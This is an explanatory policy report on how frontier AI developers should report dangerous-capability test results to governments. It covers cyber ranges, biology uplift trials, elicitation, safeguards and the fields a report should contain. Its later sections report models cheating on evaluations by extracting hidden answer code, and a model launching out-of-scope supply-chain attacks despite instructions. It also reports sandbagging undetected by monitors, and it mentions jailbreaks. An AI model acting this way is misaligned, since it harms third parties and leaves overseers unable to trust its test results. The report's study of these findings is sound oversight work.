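# Reporting Frontier AI Evaluation Results to Governments

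## Background: how models are tested and how governments learn the results

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that train them, known as developers or labs, test how good they are and whether they could help someone cause serious harm. The governments of the United States and the United Kingdom have set up offices that run their own tests. The ways a government can get test results differ a good deal in timing and in how much the government has to take on trust.

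A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The kind that matters most to governments is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests for abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping to build a weapon. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished it from the alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A model that does well on alignment can still be a concern. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves.

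### A cyber test and a biology test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which takes 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Testers direct the model to attack, limit how much text it may process, and count the steps it completes. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

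The simulated network has no active defenders, lacks the defensive software that companies often run, and does not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the result showed Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

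Biology is harder to test, because a person has to carry out the work by hand. The usual measure is "uplift", which is how much better people do with a model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an inventory of materials, but no protocols.

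The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial had little power to detect a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data across tasks afterwards, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

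A computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), produced very different results. It gave novices eight groups of biology tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task groups that had expert scores. The two studies are compatible, since answering a question about a laboratory procedure is different from keeping cells alive through several rounds of culture, but an official who saw only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

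### What elicitation and safeguards do to the result

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. It can change a score substantially. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each model could use on a task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

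McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 "capture-the-flag" cybersecurity tasks, short exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. The results are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, and a larger token budget would probably have produced higher scores. The shortfall may also grow over time, because newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, and tests with a small fixed budget can miss much of that progress.

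Test conditions can also overstate how well a model would do in ordinary use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. This added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. People who ask a model a hard question can seldom tell it whether each attempt is right. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI evaluation, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of token budgets, together with the rules of the test.

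Users also differ in how well they elicit a model's capabilities. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model or its users from using a harmful ability. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add filters that screen questions and answers, and check who holds an account. These measures can lower a test score without changing what the underlying model can do. If a model with safeguards fails a test, it may lack the ability, or it may have refused. Testers therefore distinguish pre-mitigation results, measured without safeguards, from post-mitigation results, measured with them. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters off.

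A government may well want both figures, because the pre-mitigation figure better indicates what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model, while the post-mitigation figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

### Where the tests fall in a model's life

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers using very large amounts of data. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers start testing before training, by evaluating earlier or smaller models and trying to forecast what the next one will be able to do. They also recommended testing at regular intervals during training, with the option of pausing if the results are worrying enough.

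Training produces intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers often keep improving a model after the first usable checkpoint. UK AISI received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The older one produced the results above. The newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both had the same name, and AISI concluded that large gains in capability do not always come with a new release. A test result therefore applies to a particular version of a model and can go out of date within the life of a single product.

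Next, or at the same time, comes internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write software. Outsiders may not know at this point that the model exists. The developer can test it freely, and its researchers know the design and have deeper access than an outsider would usually get. Government testers can come in at this stage only if the developer lets them. In the United States they belong to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose name was the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and has officially been CAISSI since autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards institute to which CAISI belongs.)

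Many developers then give limited access to chosen partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The newer Mythos checkpoint also went to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Limited access exposes a model to real use on a small scale, which provides evidence that a laboratory test cannot.

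Testing continues after a model's public release. Shevlane and colleagues give two reasons to keep testing: users find applications and prompting tricks that nobody foresaw, and developers keep changing the model or connecting it to new tools. CAISI's agreements with developers cover tests both before and after release.

### Four routes to a government

The most direct route is a report from the developer. The company tests its model and sends the results to a government office, perhaps with an explanation of how it ran the tests and what it plans to do about the results. These reports are the main subject here, and the other routes matter where they supply information for them or replace them.

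A government can also run its own tests on a model that the developer provides. It then has less need to rely on the company's figures, and it can use secret threat information that no company has. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from several agencies take part. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure the model's abilities more directly. But the government depends on the developer for access, and it usually has less time with the model and knows less about its design. Its tests work well as a check on a developer's report, but they could replace that report only for the models the government receives and the abilities it knows how to test.

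Officials can also learn from the system cards that developers commonly publish when they release a model. A system card describes the model's abilities, the tests it was given and its safeguards. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies agreed to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. Every government can read a system card as soon as it is published, and outside experts can criticise it. However, system cards usually appear only around the time of release, and developers have good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

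Finally, a government may learn of a capability because something has gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which cites Reuters. Such an incident can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed or that nobody reported, but the harm may already have happened.

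Governments also share information with developers. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Without such sharing, a developer could not know how its model had done on a secret test. The CAISI agreements also provide for information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, so a government tester who finds a weakness can tell the company that can fix it.

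### The American arrangements since 2023

The United States has changed its arrangements several times in a little over three years:

- **July 2023.** Seven companies, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and share information on managing AI risks with governments and others.
- **October 2023.** President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, as CGTN (2026) summarises it, required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025.
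- **August 2024.** The AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.
- **May 2026.** CAISI, as the institute had by then become, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **June 2026.** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, in the account of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them.
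- **September 2026.** Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it.

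## Why a government would need to be told

Most of the American arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Whether a government should insist on more depends on what it could do with the results and whether it would hear about them anyway.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting three goals. It should make the people who deal with AI risks aware of them, give developers a reason to adopt safer practices, and let policymakers see enough of the technology to respond to new dangers. The paper also calls for developers to share information with one another, on condition that each contributes. This could partly serve the second goal, but the third requires reporting to the government.

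The argument for such a report has five premises:

1. Some test results bear on public safety before outsiders can see the model.
2. Some responses, such as protecting state networks or preparing health services, are open only to governments.
3. Without a reporting channel, governments would learn of these results too late or too vaguely to respond.
4. Governments can use the information well.
5. The benefits of reporting exceed its costs.

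If all five are true, developers should report. Someone who distrusts the state could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion, because those three show only that a government lacks information it could use.

### Results that matter before release

The best public evidence for the first premise comes from The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and its builders arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence for the attacker to find. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, so a model that could take over a small, weakly defended network existed before the public could use it.

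By May, a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already matched the first Mythos checkpoint's 3 completions in 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though the newer Mythos checkpoint was ahead of it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI but was still far behind the leading US models.

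Across its cyber tests, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release and users can often remove its safeguards. It also warns against using the figure to predict when open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, a government that heard about Mythos Preview in April had only weeks before a second company had a comparable model, but probably several months before anyone could run one without safeguards.

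Critics can reasonably argue that such tests are too unreliable to act on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. Even a government institute with early access can misjudge how fast models are improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

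The same thing happened with Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, and was solved the first time it was used. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

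Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats to the perfect score: a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, the testers had turned off an important Windows security feature, and no security team was watching the network. But better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems fair of the models' skill once inside a network, but it is less convincing for their ability to break in from outside, because the error made breaking in much easier.

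The reliability a government needs from a test depends on how it plans to use the result. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Removing needless internet connections is worthwhile even if the test overstates the danger, but a government would need much stronger evidence to block a release. Because tests can be unreliable, developers have a reason to report the test conditions along with the score.

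### What only a government can do

Some responses require powers that only a state has. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 directs federal agencies to issue binding security directives for civilian government systems. After a worrying biology result, a health ministry could buy vaccines, look harder for outbreaks or warn hospitals. A government would also have to replace the cryptography in its own systems. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) saw a "significant threat" to this cryptography from AI companies' discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing.

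But private organisations do much of the defensive work. Software companies fix their own products, and Anthropic set up its own initiative to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If companies have to protect themselves by following old advice, it is not obvious why the government needs to know about a particular model.

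A government can reach many more organisations than a developer working with chosen partners. The NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Knowing about a new capability also helps officials decide which old advice has become urgent.

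Governments also have their own networks to defend. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was "AI-enabled", and some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News. An AI developer can warn such a department but cannot order it to change its systems. The second premise is therefore true, although many of the most useful defences are controlled by organisations that a government can advise but often cannot compel.

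### Whether governments would find out anyway

Developers already publish system cards, which officials can read. A separate channel for reporting to governments would be redundant if the cards contained enough information and came out early enough.

Developers' published reports leave out a lot, at least on biology and chemistry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares these reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for describing such tests. There were seven criteria that no report met. Among other things, the reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what result would have shown the developer's conclusion to be wrong. An official who reads that a model did badly on a test therefore cannot tell how hard the testers tried to get it to do well. Some of these details could help an attacker, which is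 a good reason to leave them out of a public system card, but that reason does not apply to a confidential report.

System cards also come late, usually around the time of release. Outside evaluators may know more before then but be unable to publish it. Those who tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release were under non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's approval to publish findings from that period, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Records of past harm do not supply the missing information. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from deployed systems but not near misses or anticipated risks.

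Governments may not be able to rely on developers to tell them voluntarily. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have done much better without inventing anything new.

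This scheme includes transparency towards outsiders in "risk governance", where the median score was 20%. That score also covers audits, board oversight and decision-making, so it only roughly reflects companies' promises to share results. The wording of the frameworks is more informative. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Officials relying on these documents would struggle to tell which results a company would consider serious enough to mention.

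The study acknowledges that its scores have limits. The scorers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and had to use their judgement. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Anthropic's top score was only 34%, for example, yet UK AISI was able to test Mythos Preview before deployment.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller frameworks, although these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. In the same month as Stelling and colleagues' study, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) graded eight developers from A- to D- for information sharing. A government that relied on goodwill would probably hear most from the companies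 that were already most open.

A government also needs to know whether a developer has dealt with a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 of them as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

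The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluation, would count as not having responded. The 86% suggests that officials who rely on the public record usually cannot tell whether anyone acted on a finding, but it does not show how often companies ignored one.

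The third premise is strongest for details and follow-up, which system cards and frameworks do not reliably provide. It is weaker for headline results on the best-known models, because UK AISI and CAISI already test some of those models before release. But they need the developers' agreement to get access, and testing every company's models takes time. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, it named only OpenAI models and said it expected to test other companies' models later.

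### Whether governments would use the information well

The Belfer study offers less support for the fourth premise. It found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Public evidence may understate what governments did, and a warning like the NCSC's needs no binding force. Even so, governments and the public already had these findings, and in most cases no visible action followed, a problem that a reporting channel alone would not fix.

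Kolt and colleagues say that a government body that receives sensitive information needs the security to protect it, the expertise to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond to it, and enough independence to respond impartially. They think governments still have to develop this combination, which will take significant time and talent.

A more serious worry is that a state might exploit a capability rather than defend against it. If a developer reports that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaws for its own operations. American policy gives some grounds for this worry. The Congressional Research Service writes that the review period under Executive Order 14409 is meant to give agencies time to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. The agencies responsible for the classified tests include the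 NSA and the Defense Department. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

Such agencies would not need a reporting channel to get powerful models, since they can buy access and the June directive tells them to seek it. But a report might give them a head start. An agency that sees a model before other trusted partners could look for software flaws before the software's maintainers know of the new danger. The objection is therefore strongest against a channel that ends at an intelligence agency. It is much weaker if an office responsible for defence receives the report at the same time and can warn the software's makers. The fourth premise depends on choices like this, so it may not hold for every government or office.

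### What reporting would cost

A government file of dangerous findings would itself be a target. The Congressional Research Service identifies this risk in the American plan, which would concentrate possibly sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems. The risk is hard to dismiss, since The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

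The damage from a leaked report would depend on what it contains. UK AISI publishes the number of attempts in which a model completed an attack, which gives an attacker little practical help. A working exploit or a detailed laboratory protocol would help far more. A government could often decide whether to issue a warning without holding such material, and testers who did need it could examine it on the developer's premises. The developer already has the material and may also be a target. A report creates another copy to protect, but the government can reduce this added risk by asking for less.

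The other main burden falls on developers, and would be heaviest for smaller ones, which have fewer people to run tests and write reports. The computing may be cheap: a successful Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security. Building the test takes time and expertise, but a government institute can do that once and then use the test on many companies' models. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

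Exempting smaller developers would be risky because one of them could release a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody could recall. UK AISI says that open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to those seen in Zero Energy may appear in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If they do, defenders have between a month and a little over a year to prepare. A few extra months' warning would help them enough to justify a good deal of paperwork, provided that the government passed the warning on.

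## What a report should contain

A good report helps an official decide whom to warn, how quickly, and what to ask the developer next. Anything that would not affect such a decision gives the developer more work and leaves the government with another secret to protect. Eleven fields seem worth having:

| Field | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Model version and stage | Whether the result still applies to the model people are using |
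| Threat tested | Which agencies and organisations to warn |
| Test design and human baseline | How far to expect the same result against real targets |
| Elicitation effort | Whether to accept a low score or ask for a longer test |
| Results with uncertainty | Whether the change since the last model is large enough to act on |
| Results with and without safeguards | Whether to press for better safeguards or better protection against theft |
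| Known flaws | Whether to repeat the test before acting |
| Who has access | How urgent a warning is |
| Security of the model's weights | Whether to help the developer keep thieves out |
| Planned release date | When defensive work has to be finished |
| Expected capability of the next model | Which slower preparations to start now |

### Describing the model and the test

Governments often test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. After AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A report should therefore identify the checkpoint by date, and the developer should correct the report when something changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),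 for example, has a dated change log, in which one entry corrects medical test results from a misconfigured evaluation.

A developer can send a first report before it has final results. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. "Critical" means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement came 27 days before the model's release.

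The threat field should name an attacker, a target and a goal, since "cyber" alone is too broad. In Zero Energy, the model had no login credentials and had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the model could help a human attacker. The result therefore justifies a warning about autonomous attacks, but is weak evidence of what an experienced criminal could do with the model's help. The report should also have room for abilities that nobody set out to test. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

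Small choices in test design can change what a score means. AISI disabled internet access throughout Zero Energy, according to Mathur. In another cyber exercise, AISI deliberately allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it.

A report should also describe how difficult each test is. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public cyber benchmark, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaw. The perfect score shows that ExploitBench is too easy to find the model's limits. A human baseline also helps officials judge difficulty. For example, they can better interpret a model's completion of The Last Ones if they know that a human would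 need about 20 hours.

The elicitation field should give the number of attempts, the tools, the token limit, and the time and money spent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These prices would deter few criminal groups, so their main obstacle would be getting such a model without its safeguards.

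Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Asking developers to describe their elicitation effort should weaken that effect, because an official could see when a reassuring score came from a superficial test.

A report should give a range for each result as well as a number. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, whereas AISI's later figure was 3. The difference hardly matters, because with 3 successes in 10 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (a 95% interval). Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

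### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a government needs both sets of results because the right response depends on the combination:

- **No dangerous ability, reliable refusals.** The model is probably safe to release, even with open weights.
- **No dangerous ability, poor refusals.** The model may be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable one.
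- **Dangerous ability, reliable refusals.** The developer may be able to offer the model through its own service, but should not release the weights and has to protect them from theft.
- **Dangerous ability, poor refusals.** The developer should not release the model in any form until it has stronger safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published and found three gaps. First, companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Second, they lacked common methods and terms. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it still refused, and models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Third, many results were too vague to use. Meta summed up its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing detailed comparisons of the model with and without safeguards.

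The review covers models from 2024 and earlier. It found that outside testers mostly had access to models with their safeguards on, which has since changed, at least for AISI and CAISI.

To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured ability indirectly, using about 400 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP-Chem set. These questions cover knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. Another AI-based tool then judged whether each model had complied.

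GPT-4o and o1 were about equally knowledgeable, answering 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with only 10–15%. If 60% is the highest acceptable knowledge score, OpenAI should have improved GPT-4o's refusals before deploying it, whereas for o1 it should have concentrated on preventing theft and malicious retraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but scored only 55% and 45% for knowledge, so they would have been less dangerous if stolen.

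These figures illustrate the argument but are a poor guide to how dangerous the models are. The sample of 39 requests is small, and knowing the answer to a chemistry question is not enough to make a weapon. The conclusions also depend on the threshold. If 80% were acceptable, all four models might be fit for release. A refusal rate also does not show how well a model would resist a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues therefore also want developers to report how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards. This third result should go in the same field.

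A report should cover both how reliably a model refuses and what it can do, including abilities that its refusals hide. A developer could argue that its model is safe by showing only that it cannot do harm or that it reliably refuses to, but Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should also help people plan for worst cases and for more capable models. Their argument is particularly strong for reports to governments, which have to prepare for theft of the model and for its successors.

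A more practical objection is that a developer may have to create a version of the model without safeguards for the test, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think tight security can deal with this risk. If the main safeguard is a separate filter, the developer can turn it off for the test instead of training another model.

The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice already asked for a comparison of risk with and without safeguards in its Model Report.

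### When the model cheats

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

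METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest would put it far ahead of both. The middle figure is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, as only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports.

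METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This judgement and the reasons for it would be more useful to an official than any of the three figures.

A report should include the number of attempts that involved suspected cheating, the scores under different ways of counting those attempts, and a description of what the model did. The description matters because some forms of cheating take real skill. The report should also include the test instructions, because METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Nearly all reports will have some cheating to describe, since AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

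If the result comes from an outside tester, the report should also say whether the developer could edit what the tester wrote. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on confidential information.

### When the score depends on the setting

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning it corrupted open-source code that others rely on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol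 and zero for GPT-5.5.

The classifiers were off, so the results don't estimate how often customers would see Astra attack strangers. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. The results therefore don't show that Astra attacks strangers in nearly a third of its cyber work, or that it behaves almost five times as badly as Sol.

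The comparison with Sol is also hard to interpret because completing an attack takes both willingness and skill, so a weaker model might try just as often and fail. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A report should give attempted and completed attacks separately and describe what the model was told.

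AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the exercise to a list of local systems. Even then, Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target, according to Help Net Security. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol a few weeks before AISI published these results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings may be correct, since ordinary coding gives a model fewer chances to attack than a hacking exercise does. An official who saw only one of them would misjudge how the models compare for some uses.

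A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring. The report should describe what the tester did to check for sandbagging.

### Access, security and the next model

The access field should list who can use the model, and with which tools and safeguards. Officials have more time to respond when only a few researchers can use a model than when outside partners already have it. OpenAI restricted use of Astra-based models for an initial period before making them more widely available inside the company as coding agents. An official would want to know when such a period ends.

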